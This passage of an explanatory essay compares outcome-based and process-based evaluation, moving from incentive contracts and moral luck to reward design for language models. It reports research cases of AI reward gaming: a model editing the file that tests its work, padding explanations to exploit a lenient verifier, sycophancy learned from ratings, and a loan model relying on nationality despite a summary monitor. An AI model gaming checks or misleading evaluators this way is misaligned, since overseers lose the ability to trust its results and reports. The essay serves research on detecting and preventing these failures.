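A more basic challenge comes from letting the worker do more than work or slack, the only choices in the example. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024) consider a worker who can choose how likely each result is, at some cost. They find that the best contract compensates the worker for the marginal cost of making each result more likely, regardless of what the result reveals.

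For instance, suppose the worker can choose any probability of success *p* from 40% upwards, and that this takes 6.25 × (*p* − 0.4)² units of effort. Reaching 80% still takes 1 unit, but the worker can now slack off slightly. At 80%, the effort required rises with *p* at a rate of 12.5 × 0.4 = 5, so the gap between *S* and *F* must be 5 rather than 2.5. The employer has to pay 36 for success and 1 for failure, or 29 on average, and the calculation doesn't use a likelihood ratio.

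The two approaches can lead to different contracts when there are more than two possible results. In one of Stole's examples, a middling result is four times as likely after slacking as after effort, while a poor result is only 1.25 times as likely. If the worker can only work or slack, the employer should pay least for the middling result. But a worker with more control over the result would turn middling results into poor ones. In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, pay never falls as results improve.

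Using the same kind of model, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) conclude in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* that shareholders who value every dollar of revenue and cost equally can simply tie a chief executive's pay to net income. Under earlier theory, pay should give more weight to the items that are less noisy or respond more to the executive's effort. Four in five performance awards to chief executives depend on accounting figures, most commonly income and sales.

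Which model fits better probably depends on the job. A chief executive has many ways to shape a company's results, whereas Holmstrom's repairman may have little choice beyond how carefully to work. In both models, people earn less when they fail, but not because anyone believes they did something wrong.

### When watching the decision makes it worse

In Holmstrom's model, more information never hurts an employer, because the employer commits in advance to how it will use the information. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied people who are motivated by their reputation and whose evaluators make no such commitment. He found that these people can make worse decisions when evaluators observe their decisions as well as the outcomes.

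His numerical example applies to a fund manager who must predict whether a share will rise or fall. Half of all shares rise, and half of all managers are able. An able manager recognises every share that will rise but can only guess about those that will fall. A weak manager always guesses. Managers don't know whether they are able or weak, but they want investors to think they are able.

If investors learn only whether the prediction was correct, managers do best by following their own judgment. Able managers are then right 75% of the time and weak ones 50%, for an average of 62.5%. A correct prediction raises the probability that the manager is able from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%.

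Now let investors see the prediction too. If managers followed their own judgment, investors would draw the following conclusions.

| | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager predicted a rise | 67% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |
| Manager predicted a fall | 0% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |

Predicting a rise is never worse for a manager's reputation than predicting a fall and may be much better, so a manager who expects a fall will still predict a rise. Once every manager does this, predictions are right only half the time and investors learn nothing about which managers are able, so investors would have been better off promising not to look.

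The problem arises only when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able managers also recognised at least three-quarters of falling shares, they would follow their own judgment even when investors could see their choices, and investors would gain by watching. Prat also shows that the fear of being proved wrong discourages conformity, so evaluators can safely see more of the decisions when the evaluators are more likely to see the consequences. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, doesn't let citizens see documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

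A 1992 study that Prat cites found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds closely and discussed strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. This is consistent with Prat's theory, though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that revealing consequences can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible may then pick the more likely answer when the safer one would be better.

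### Two reckless drivers

Philosophers have a similar dispute about blame. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel discusses a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. A driver who hits nobody has been reckless and lucky, while one who kills a pedestrian is to blame for the death and will probably face a manslaughter charge.

Two drivers are equally drunk and swerve in the same way, and one of them kills a child. Neither could control whether a child was there. Most people think nobody deserves blame for things outside their control, but most also place more blame on the driver who killed the child. Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, in which people judge someone partly on what was beyond that person's control.

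Some philosophers reply that the death affects only the evidence about what the driver deserves. Norvin Richards, for example, argued in *Luck and Desert* (1986) that the two drivers may deserve the same, but that other people have better grounds for condemning the one who did harm. Suppose the police know only that both drivers had been drinking, and that half of such drivers are slightly drunk and half very drunk. If the very drunk are four times as likely to kill someone, a death raises the probability that a driver was very drunk from 50% to 80%. For a driver who got home safely, the probability stays close to 50%, because nearly all drivers of both kinds get home safely. People who put more blame on the driver who killed someone may therefore be reasoning well about how reckless each driver was.

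Removing the uncertainty tests this reply. Suppose breath tests show that the drivers were equally drunk, and cameras in both cars show the same speed, the same empty-looking street and the same swerve. The likelihood ratio of the death is now 1, so if the death matters only as evidence, the two drivers should receive the same blame.

Many people would still blame them differently, just as participants in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment punished workers for an unlucky die roll. Richards can explain this as a habit that makes sense when fault is hidden and persists when it isn't, but that wouldn't justify the extra blame. To justify it, someone would have to argue that causing a death is worse in itself, however the driver behaved.

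Part of that argument can be true even if both drunk drivers deserve equal blame. The driver who killed the child owes the parents an apology and perhaps compensation, and will probably feel terrible for years. But Nagel observes that a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible too. He may also owe the parents something. These burdens come from having caused the death, so they don't show that one of the drunk drivers was more at fault.

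### Punishing the unlucky driver

Even if the drivers are equally to blame, a court might have a reason to punish them differently. David Lewis compared this to a lottery in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Two people who attempt the same crime run the same risk of the heavier sentence, and chance decides who gets it. The employer who pays 30.25 or 9 also runs a lottery among people who behaved alike, but does so because it can't see their effort. A court with both recordings can't give that reason, because it can see how each driver behaved.

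Holmstrom's analysis of accident insurance supports the same conclusion. If a customer's care affects only the chance of an accident and not its size, a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible (the part of the loss that customers pay themselves) for every accident. Similarly, staying sober affects whether a car leaves the road but not whether a child is standing where it lands. A court that knew about every swerve could deter drunk drivers by penalising all swerves equally. A heavier penalty for drivers who happened to hit a child would add risk without giving anyone a better reason to stay sober.

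In practice, most swerves go unrecorded, while the police investigate nearly every death. If one swerve in 1,000 kills somebody, and a fine of 50 per swerve would deter drivers, a court that hears only about the deaths would have to impose a fine of 50,000 to deter a driver who is indifferent to risk. Many drivers couldn't pay that, so fines for killing would deter too little, and the police would also need to stop drunk drivers who had hurt nobody. When the police stop one, they have direct evidence of the fault, so the argument for waiting to see whether someone dies no longer applies.

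Where courts do have to rely on deaths, deterrence can justify a heavier sentence without implying that the driver was more reckless than those who got home safely. An employer who pays 9 after a failure can still honestly give the worker a good reference, and a judge who imposes the heavier sentence can say that a luckier driver might have been just as much at fault.

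## When should an AI system be rewarded for results and when for reasoning?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. To train a language model on mathematics, for example, a developer has it write several solutions to the same problem, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make solutions like the highest-rewarded ones more likely. After many thousands of problems, the model may solve problems quite differently from how it did before training.

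An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A program might compare the model's answer with the known one and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* depends on the steps that led to the answer. It might be the share of steps that a person or another model considers correct.

Here the model is the decision maker, its reasoning is the decision, its final answer is the outcome, and the evaluator is whatever calculates the reward. An evaluator that gives outcome rewards checks only the final answer, like a hospital board that learns whether the patient lived but never reads the file, so it can't tell whether the reasoning was sound. A process reward requires the evaluator to read the record of the reasoning, but the model wrote that record, and the evaluator may not understand it.

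### What a right answer reveals

Suppose that 40% of a model's solutions are sound, and that 95% of the sound solutions and 30% of the flawed ones are marked correct. The other 5% of sound solutions might contain a slip in the last line, or may be right but in an unexpected format, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a common weakness of automatic marking. Out of 1,000 solutions, 380 are sound and marked correct, and 180 are flawed and marked correct. A correct mark therefore raises the probability that the reasoning was sound from 40% to 380/560, or 68%.

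If only 2% of flawed solutions get the right answer, there are 12 of them instead of 180, and the probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning rises to 380/392, or 97%. A wrong answer is strong evidence of flawed reasoning in both cases, lowering the probability of sound reasoning to 5% in the first and 3% in the second.

How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer depends largely on the type of question. A random guess is right 25% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but only 0.1% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that the model could learn to pick the right letter without mastering the clinical logic.

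But models can guess better than chance. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer competition math problems without any working. The model's 64 most likely answers included the right one for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the test. The researchers suspect that it had memorized many answers from its training data. A correct answer that is hard to guess is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning only if the model hasn't seen it before.

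### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang and colleagues had people examine right answers from the same model, which a developer had trained with its usual outcome reward. They sorted the faults in the working into six types. In one, the model checks a rule for a few numbers and declares it true for all of them. In another, an invalid method happens to give the right number, as when someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4. In a third, which they call "Miracle Steps", the right answer appears after working that doesn't lead to it. When the model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its top candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. This is consistent with the model recalling answers, but doesn't prove that it was.

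More capable models also made these mistakes. On 32 problems, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which every right answer from their small model came from flawed reasoning.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for right answers that came from guessing, numerical search or similar shortcuts instead of a proper derivation. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from the much weaker GPT-4.1. On this measure, a right answer was much more likely to come from a proper derivation when the stronger model produced it.

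Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to the hardest set. Difficulty wasn't the only factor, since the rate was only 16% on a demanding physics test whose answers are formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas.

However, a shortcut can be sound reasoning. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is correct. The method is therefore good enough for someone who wants the primes, but not for someone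 who wants to know how well the model understands number theory.

Measurement error could also affect the figures. A panel of AI models classified the solutions and agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had accepted.

In a separate test, Ren and colleagues told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and to say so when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3% of the total, but right answers with a proper derivation fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost right answers had come from shortcuts.

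### When a computer can check the proof

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for rewarding the reasoning itself. Outcome rewards don't work for problems that ask for a proof, because there is no final number to compare. A model can also reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", though the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

One solution is to have the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. In the example with 1,000 solutions, this reduces the share of flawed proofs that pass from 30% or 2% to practically zero. A proof that passes is therefore almost certainly valid, however unreliable the model is. The distinction between outcome and process rewards mostly disappears, because the result being checked is the model's reasoning.

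A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, or whether an English explanation accompanying the proof is right. For example, a model might prove a theorem about all positive integers when the question was about all integers. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method that rewards both a model's answers to logic problems and the formal proofs it submits, but doesn't verify every step written in ordinary language. The method also doesn't treat a failure to prove or disprove a claim as evidence that the claim is undecidable, because the model may have failed to find a proof that exists.

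For proofs in ordinary language, Shao and colleagues trained a second model as the evaluator. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the evaluator earned rewards for predicting their scores. But it could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist, so they trained a third model to check the reported faults. With its help, the average quality of the evaluator's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the third model itself. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so this result doesn't depend on the evaluator's own grading.

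### Averages and lucky winners

Rewarding outcomes can be useful even when single results are misleading, because training can average over many results. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 6, and a gamble gives 10 or 0 with equal chance. When the gamble gives 10, someone judging that case alone might think it was the better choice. But over 1,000 tries of each, the safe action averages 6 and the gamble about 5. A system that learns from average rewards will choose the safe action.

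A system that copies only the best results will do the opposite. The highest payments, of 10, all came from the gamble, so the system learns to gamble every time because its data leaves out the 500 gambles that paid nothing. The hospital committee that reviewed only deaths had a similar problem.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this fault in a family of methods that were popular at the time. These methods train a model on past attempts to predict which action usually came before a given total reward. To use the model, someone asks for a high reward and takes the action it predicts. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, and a gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Two-thirds of the attempts that earned 1 used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time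 and averages

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data wouldn't help, since the proportions would stay the same. Paster and colleagues proved that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if one can't infer anything about how chance events turned out from the fact that an attempt reached the goal. They fixed this by grouping past attempts by what the system did, ignoring luck, and labeling each attempt with its group's average reward. The improved method earned the full 1 in their gambling test, where the original earned about zero. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

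Averaging also helps with flawed reasoning. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several solutions to the same problem. It gives each one an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the first example above, 56% of solutions are right, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. A right answer gets an advantage of about +0.89 and a wrong one about −1.13. Sound solutions, which are right 95% of the time, get an average advantage of +0.79, while flawed ones, which are right 30% of the time, get −0.52. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, even though 32% of the solutions it rewards are flawed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) analyses training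 with this formula and defends outcome rewards with a similar argument.

However, averaging removes only luck. If the model has memorized an answer and gives it every time, that solution's advantage is +0.89, higher than the average for sound reasoning. More training would then encourage recall over reasoning.

Averaging also can't help if none of the model's solutions are sound. If only 1% of its solutions to a very hard problem are sound, a group of eight will contain none 92% of the time. In those cases, the reward will go to whichever shortcut reached the right answer. According to *FAPO* (2025), right answers from flawed reasoning persist throughout training. They speed up progress at first, when the model can't yet solve problems properly, but may slow it later by reinforcing unreliable habits.

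### Two early comparisons and a theorem

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome rewards with process rewards on school mathematics problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), outcome rewards needed fewer human labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process rewards greatly reduced errors in the steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained two versions of a model to pick the best of many candidate solutions, one on whether the final answers were right and the other on people's judgments of each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the benefit of judging each step at about 8%.

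Labelling every step by hand is expensive, so researchers have asked whether outcomes could provide the same information. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that an evaluator can tell from outcomes alone whether a step was correct only if correct and incorrect steps lead to different distributions of outcomes, which in Bayesian terms means a likelihood ratio other than 1.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcomes are nearly as good under certain conditions. They start with a set of past attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They then choose the step-by-step rewards whose sums best fit those totals, and train on these estimates as if someone had supplied them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

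H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / |D|).

The symbols mean the following.

- The error is the difference between a policy's true average reward and its average according to the estimated rewards. A policy is a way of choosing each step.
- H is the number of steps in an attempt.
- |D| is the number of past attempts.
- |R| is the number of possible reward functions under consideration.
- C measures how well the past attempts cover what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old one did.

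The bound shrinks with more attempts, but doubling the number of steps makes it about 2.8 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes eight times as many attempts.

The proof depends on different attempts passing through the same situations. If many attempts reach the same position by different routes and then continue in different ways, errors in the estimated rewards before that position can't reliably cancel errors after it. Overrating the third step and underrating the seventh by the same amount could still fit the total for one attempt, but if the errors were large, they would show up in some of the other totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that when process rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably the training algorithm and not a lack of information in the outcomes.

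Their conditions exclude many of the cases that matter for language models. In text, the situation at each step is usually everything written so far, so two different solutions can never reach the same situation by different routes, and C has to compare whole solutions. Suppose the new policy takes a certain kind of step twice as often as the old one at each of 20 stages. C would be 2 if earlier choices didn't affect later situations, but for whole solutions it is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C behaves this way when a model's steps are single words or parts of words.

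The true reward function must also be one of those under consideration, and the outcome must be the sum of the true step rewards. A check on the final answer meets the second condition only if the answer is all that matters. Someone who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the same total as someone who divides properly, so we can't learn from this data, however much we collect, that the first method deserves less.

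Finally, the theorem covers only learning from a fixed collection of past attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that gather new data as they learn. They found a method that learns from outcomes when the situations are easy enough to cover. But they constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function. With a reward after each step, the number grows only with the square of the complexity.

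Outcomes can also supply process rewards more directly. A developer can stop a solution partway, have the model finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. If one step raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, the developer can reward that step with the increase of 30 percentage points. Jia and colleagues proved that maximizing exact rewards of this kind leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original outcome reward. Rewarding the step with the full 70% instead can lead to a worse policy, because a system may then collect rewards for staying in promising positions without finishing well. But even rewarding the increase can't detect unsound reasoning that works, since a lucky guess that puts the model on course for the right answer also raises the success rate.

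### Newer experiments

Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model on about 7,500 school mathematics problems and tested it on 1,319 others. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They also tried weighted mixtures of the process and outcome rewards, and examined the model's reasoning on 45 test questions.

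| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |

The process reward produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's summary describes that reasoning as better. The model tended to write long solutions that contradicted themselves, though the individual calculations were fine. A small outcome reward seems to have corrected this with little loss of accuracy, but 45 questions is too few to be sure. The process reward also used a complete worked solution to each problem, while the outcome reward used only the answer, so it isn't surprising that the model learned more from the process reward.

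Mang and colleagues had an AI model write a marking guide for each problem and trained another model to score whole solutions against it. After 200 training steps with this reward, their small model produced at least one correct and apparently sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of the problems in a hard competition, compared with 26.7% after training on outcomes. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed. The model that wrote the guides also supplied the training scores and judged the results, so it may have favoured solutions in the style its guides rewarded, although a manual check found no such preference.

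In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. They cut the reasoning off at each point and made the model answer immediately. If the model was just as likely to give its final answer before writing anything, the reasoning had contributed nothing. After training with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less on 19 of them. On 17, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

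If a model's reasoning is not a complete record of its decision, the answer can still give an evaluator evidence about the decision that the reasoning doesn't. On tasks where the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, a process reward scores an explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

Yu and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer and was clear enough to follow. Both qualities improved, and the model remained as accurate as before. The results also depended on the starting point, since reasoning tended to matter after training on tasks where it had already mattered. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that training on outcomes can teach a model to check individual steps, and that the gains are steadier in models already inclined to do so.

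### Evaluators that are easy to impress

An outcome reward for mathematics needs only an answer key, but a process reward needs an evaluator that can tell good reasoning from bad. If the evaluator is less capable than the model, it may reward reasoning that merely looks good. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites two earlier studies showing that feedback from someone who can't fully check a claim can teach a model to mislead.

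An evaluator that is nearly always right can still cause this. Suppose it approves 380 of the 400 sound solutions in the earlier example and rejects 580 of the 600 flawed ones. The other 20 flawed solutions use a polished style that it always approves. Before training, 95% of the solutions it approves are sound. But it approves polished flawed solutions every time and sound ones only 95% of the time, so training will favour the polished style whenever the model can produce it.

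In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a setting where they could calculate exactly how good the reasoning was. Their model had to explain why a security program allowed or blocked a request. The program considered ten features of the request, such as the user's role and past violations, and the researchers could work out which ones determined each decision. An explanation scored well if it named those features and no others.

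Training with an exact process reward raised the model's average score from 0.731 to 0.871. With an outcome reward, which checked only whether the model stated the right decision, the score ended at 0.714. The model already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of 150 training steps all the solutions in a group earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

A third reward checked whether the named features were enough to explain the decision, but didn't penalize naming too many. The model learned to name almost everything, in one case listing eight features when three would have been correct. In one run, the model scored 0.940 on this reward while its true score fell to 0.667, so an imperfect process reward did more harm than ignoring the reasoning. The same reward did some harm in all ten repetitions with other software and models, though much less than in the original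 runs.

Arunkumar and colleagues suggest testing an evaluator before training with it. They wrote pairs of good and bad explanations, including padded ones, and counted how often each evaluator preferred the worse of the two. The outcome reward did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the reward that ignored padding did so 21% of the time. The type of mistake also mattered, with overly generous evaluators doing more damage than overly strict ones because a model can learn to exploit undeserved rewards. An AI judge that made fairly few ranking mistakes and was slightly too strict did no measurable harm in its one run, which ended with a true score of 0.865.

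A process reward gives the model an incentive to make its reasoning look good, much as a lawsuit gives a physician a reason to improve the patient's file. Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were most useful for judging people with a motive to deceive. By the same logic, developers who reward reasoning have more need to keep checking results. Prat's fund managers made worse predictions when investors could watch them, which is another reason to be careful about rewarding what an evaluator likes to see.

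A model can also cheat on outcome rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a task in which a model could earn its reward by editing the file that tested its work. When trained only on the test result, the model quickly learned to do this. Another method added a second model, which learned to tell the first model's solutions from human ones, and gave an extra reward to solutions that passed for human. With this method, cheating rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, even though 10% of the human examples contained cheating.

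### Choosing a reward

An outcome reward is the better choice when a program can check the result reliably, flawed reasoning seldom succeeds, and the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Many coding and mathematics problems meet these conditions. An outcome reward also makes sense when only the result matters, as when someone just wants the six primes.

A process reward is more useful when answers are easy to guess or remember, or when sound solutions are so rare that outcomes give the model little to learn from. It may be the only option for a proof in ordinary language, or when the model already gets every answer right and the developer wants better explanations. In each case, the evaluator must be able to recognize good reasoning even after the model has learned what reasoning the evaluator rewards. As their model improved, Shao and colleagues tried to keep the evaluator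 reliable by training it on proofs that had been hard to assess.

Combining the two rewards helps most when they make different mistakes. Of the 1,000 solutions in the first example, 560 had right answers, and 380 of those (68%) were sound. If an evaluator approves 90% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones, whether or not the answer is right, it will approve 342 of the sound solutions with right answers and 54 of the flawed ones. Of these approved solutions, 86% are sound. But if the evaluator approves every solution with a right answer, the share stays at 68%. A developer can avoid this by hiding the correct answer from the evaluator, as Ren and colleagues did with their panel. Holmstrom's principle that any further evidence of effort can improve a contract also supports using both rewards.

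How the developer combines the two rewards also matters. If the reward is a simple average, a wrong answer with perfect-looking steps gets the same reward as a right answer with terrible ones. Requiring a right answer before giving any credit for the steps avoids this, but a model that rarely gets the right answer then learns little from its failures. *VeriGate* (2026) presents a method intended to add feedback on steps to GRPO while keeping the reliability of a checked answer. Palandye and colleagues' mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward did worse than either reward alone, which is a reason to test any mixture before relying on it.

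None of these methods works well when a system gives business or medical advice that nobody can check at the time and the evaluator understands the subject less well than the system. The evaluator may then have to wait and see what happens to the people who follow the advice.

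## Does waiting for consequences improve the feedback given to an AI system?

A customer asks an online shop's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution. The chatbot answers that the cheapest one does. The customer buys it, gives the conversation five stars, and learns a week later that the television is only 4K. If the shop had waited until then to ask for a rating, the customer would probably have given one star.

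Anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict whether it will help, and the advice influences that prediction. Developers commonly train chatbots on such ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a chatbot advises customers about a product, and half of its answers contain a false claim. Customers give top marks to 90% of the false answers but only 60% of the honest ones, because the truth is sometimes disappointing. An answer with top marks then has a 60% chance of containing a false claim, compared with 50% for all answers. If customers instead rate the advice after using the product, and top marks fall to 10% for false answers but stay at 60% for honest ones, that chance drops to 14%.

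*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces chatbots' tendency to agree with users to the preferences raters express, so modeling those preferences more accurately wouldn't remove it. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) argues for training on how advice affects people later instead of on their immediate approval.

### Simulated hindsight

Waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow, and deliberately giving them bad advice would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the consequences and showing them to the evaluator before asking for a judgment.

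Liang and colleagues tested whether waiting for consequences improves feedback, using chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options. The customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and usually had to ask the chatbot which options met it. A larger language model acted as the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop had given better service. In the hindsight version, it learned whether its purchase met the requirement before judging the service. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 such comparisons for each task.

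The researchers measured the true benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

In one set of shopping runs, training on immediate judgments produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average benefit to 0.18.

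Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to make imaginary purchases with the help of one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
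| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

A shop would normally see only the first row, and could not tell from it that one chatbot was much worse than the other.

### What a simulator can get wrong

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model to simulate the consequences, the average benefit was still 0.12. If a simulator misjudges whether a purchase was suitable at random 20% of the time, a suitable purchase will look suitable 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20% of the time, so honest advice still gets better feedback on average. But the errors must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by describing the product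 more favourably.

Averaging can't correct for consequences that the simulator always leaves out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, for $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. After buying it, the customer would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. The true benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, but the evaluator had no reason to mark the advice down. Liang and colleagues also tested a fuller form of hindsight that reveals all the relevant information.

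A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues proved that judging two policies by their first *N* steps of consequences misstates the difference in their total benefit by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

γ is the weight of a benefit one step later relative to the same benefit now, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits per step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits range from −1 to 1, the error could be as large as 6.3 after 10 steps but only 0.09 after 50. This assumes that the simulated steps are correct, which is harder to ensure for a year of medical treatment than for a television's resolution.

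The simulated people may be less realistic than the simulated products. Liang and colleagues compared their simulator with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and its choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten. That is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about 5% of the time.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were too cooperative or knew too much. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models meant to simulate a student with a misconception abandoned it after receiving feedback, even when the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated customer who knows too much might recognise a false claim and not buy the product, in which case training would not penalise a claim that would have fooled a real customer.

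Real users hide some of their reactions, often rewording a request without saying that the first answer was unsatisfactory. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators trained to produce a user's private thoughts and a rating after each answer. The trained simulators' ratings matched human ratings more closely than those of simulators that were only given instructions.

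### Rewarding foresight instead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the opposite for future systems that are more capable than their overseers. They worry about tasks with many steps, in which an early step can affect the measurement of later results. Suppose that 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones appear to succeed. Apparent success then quadruples the odds that a plan was good. If the system learns to influence the measurement so that 95% of bad plans appear to succeed, apparent success becomes slight evidence that a plan was bad.

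Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step with the highest total of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much a step will help later, made without seeing what happens. Later results don't affect the reward for the step, so training gives the system no incentive to take it for the sake of a result the overseer didn't foresee.

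Suppose one step earns an approval score of 5 and later rewards of 5, while a second step puzzles the overseer and earns an approval score of 2 but later rewards of 10. Ordinary training favours the second step, while MONA favours the first. Ordinary training is right if the 10 reflects a real success. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the later reward was reliable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move.

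The experimenters compared ordinary training with MONA in three small experiments, giving both methods the same rewards for each step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led to higher scores on the model's own tests but worse programs, as measured by separate tests. In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and was told not to consider nationality. Its decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training, despite a monitor that checked the summaries, but not after MONA. The experimenters had made nationality a perfect predictor of the "correct" decision and cash flow only 70% accurate, so ignoring nationality meant a lower score.

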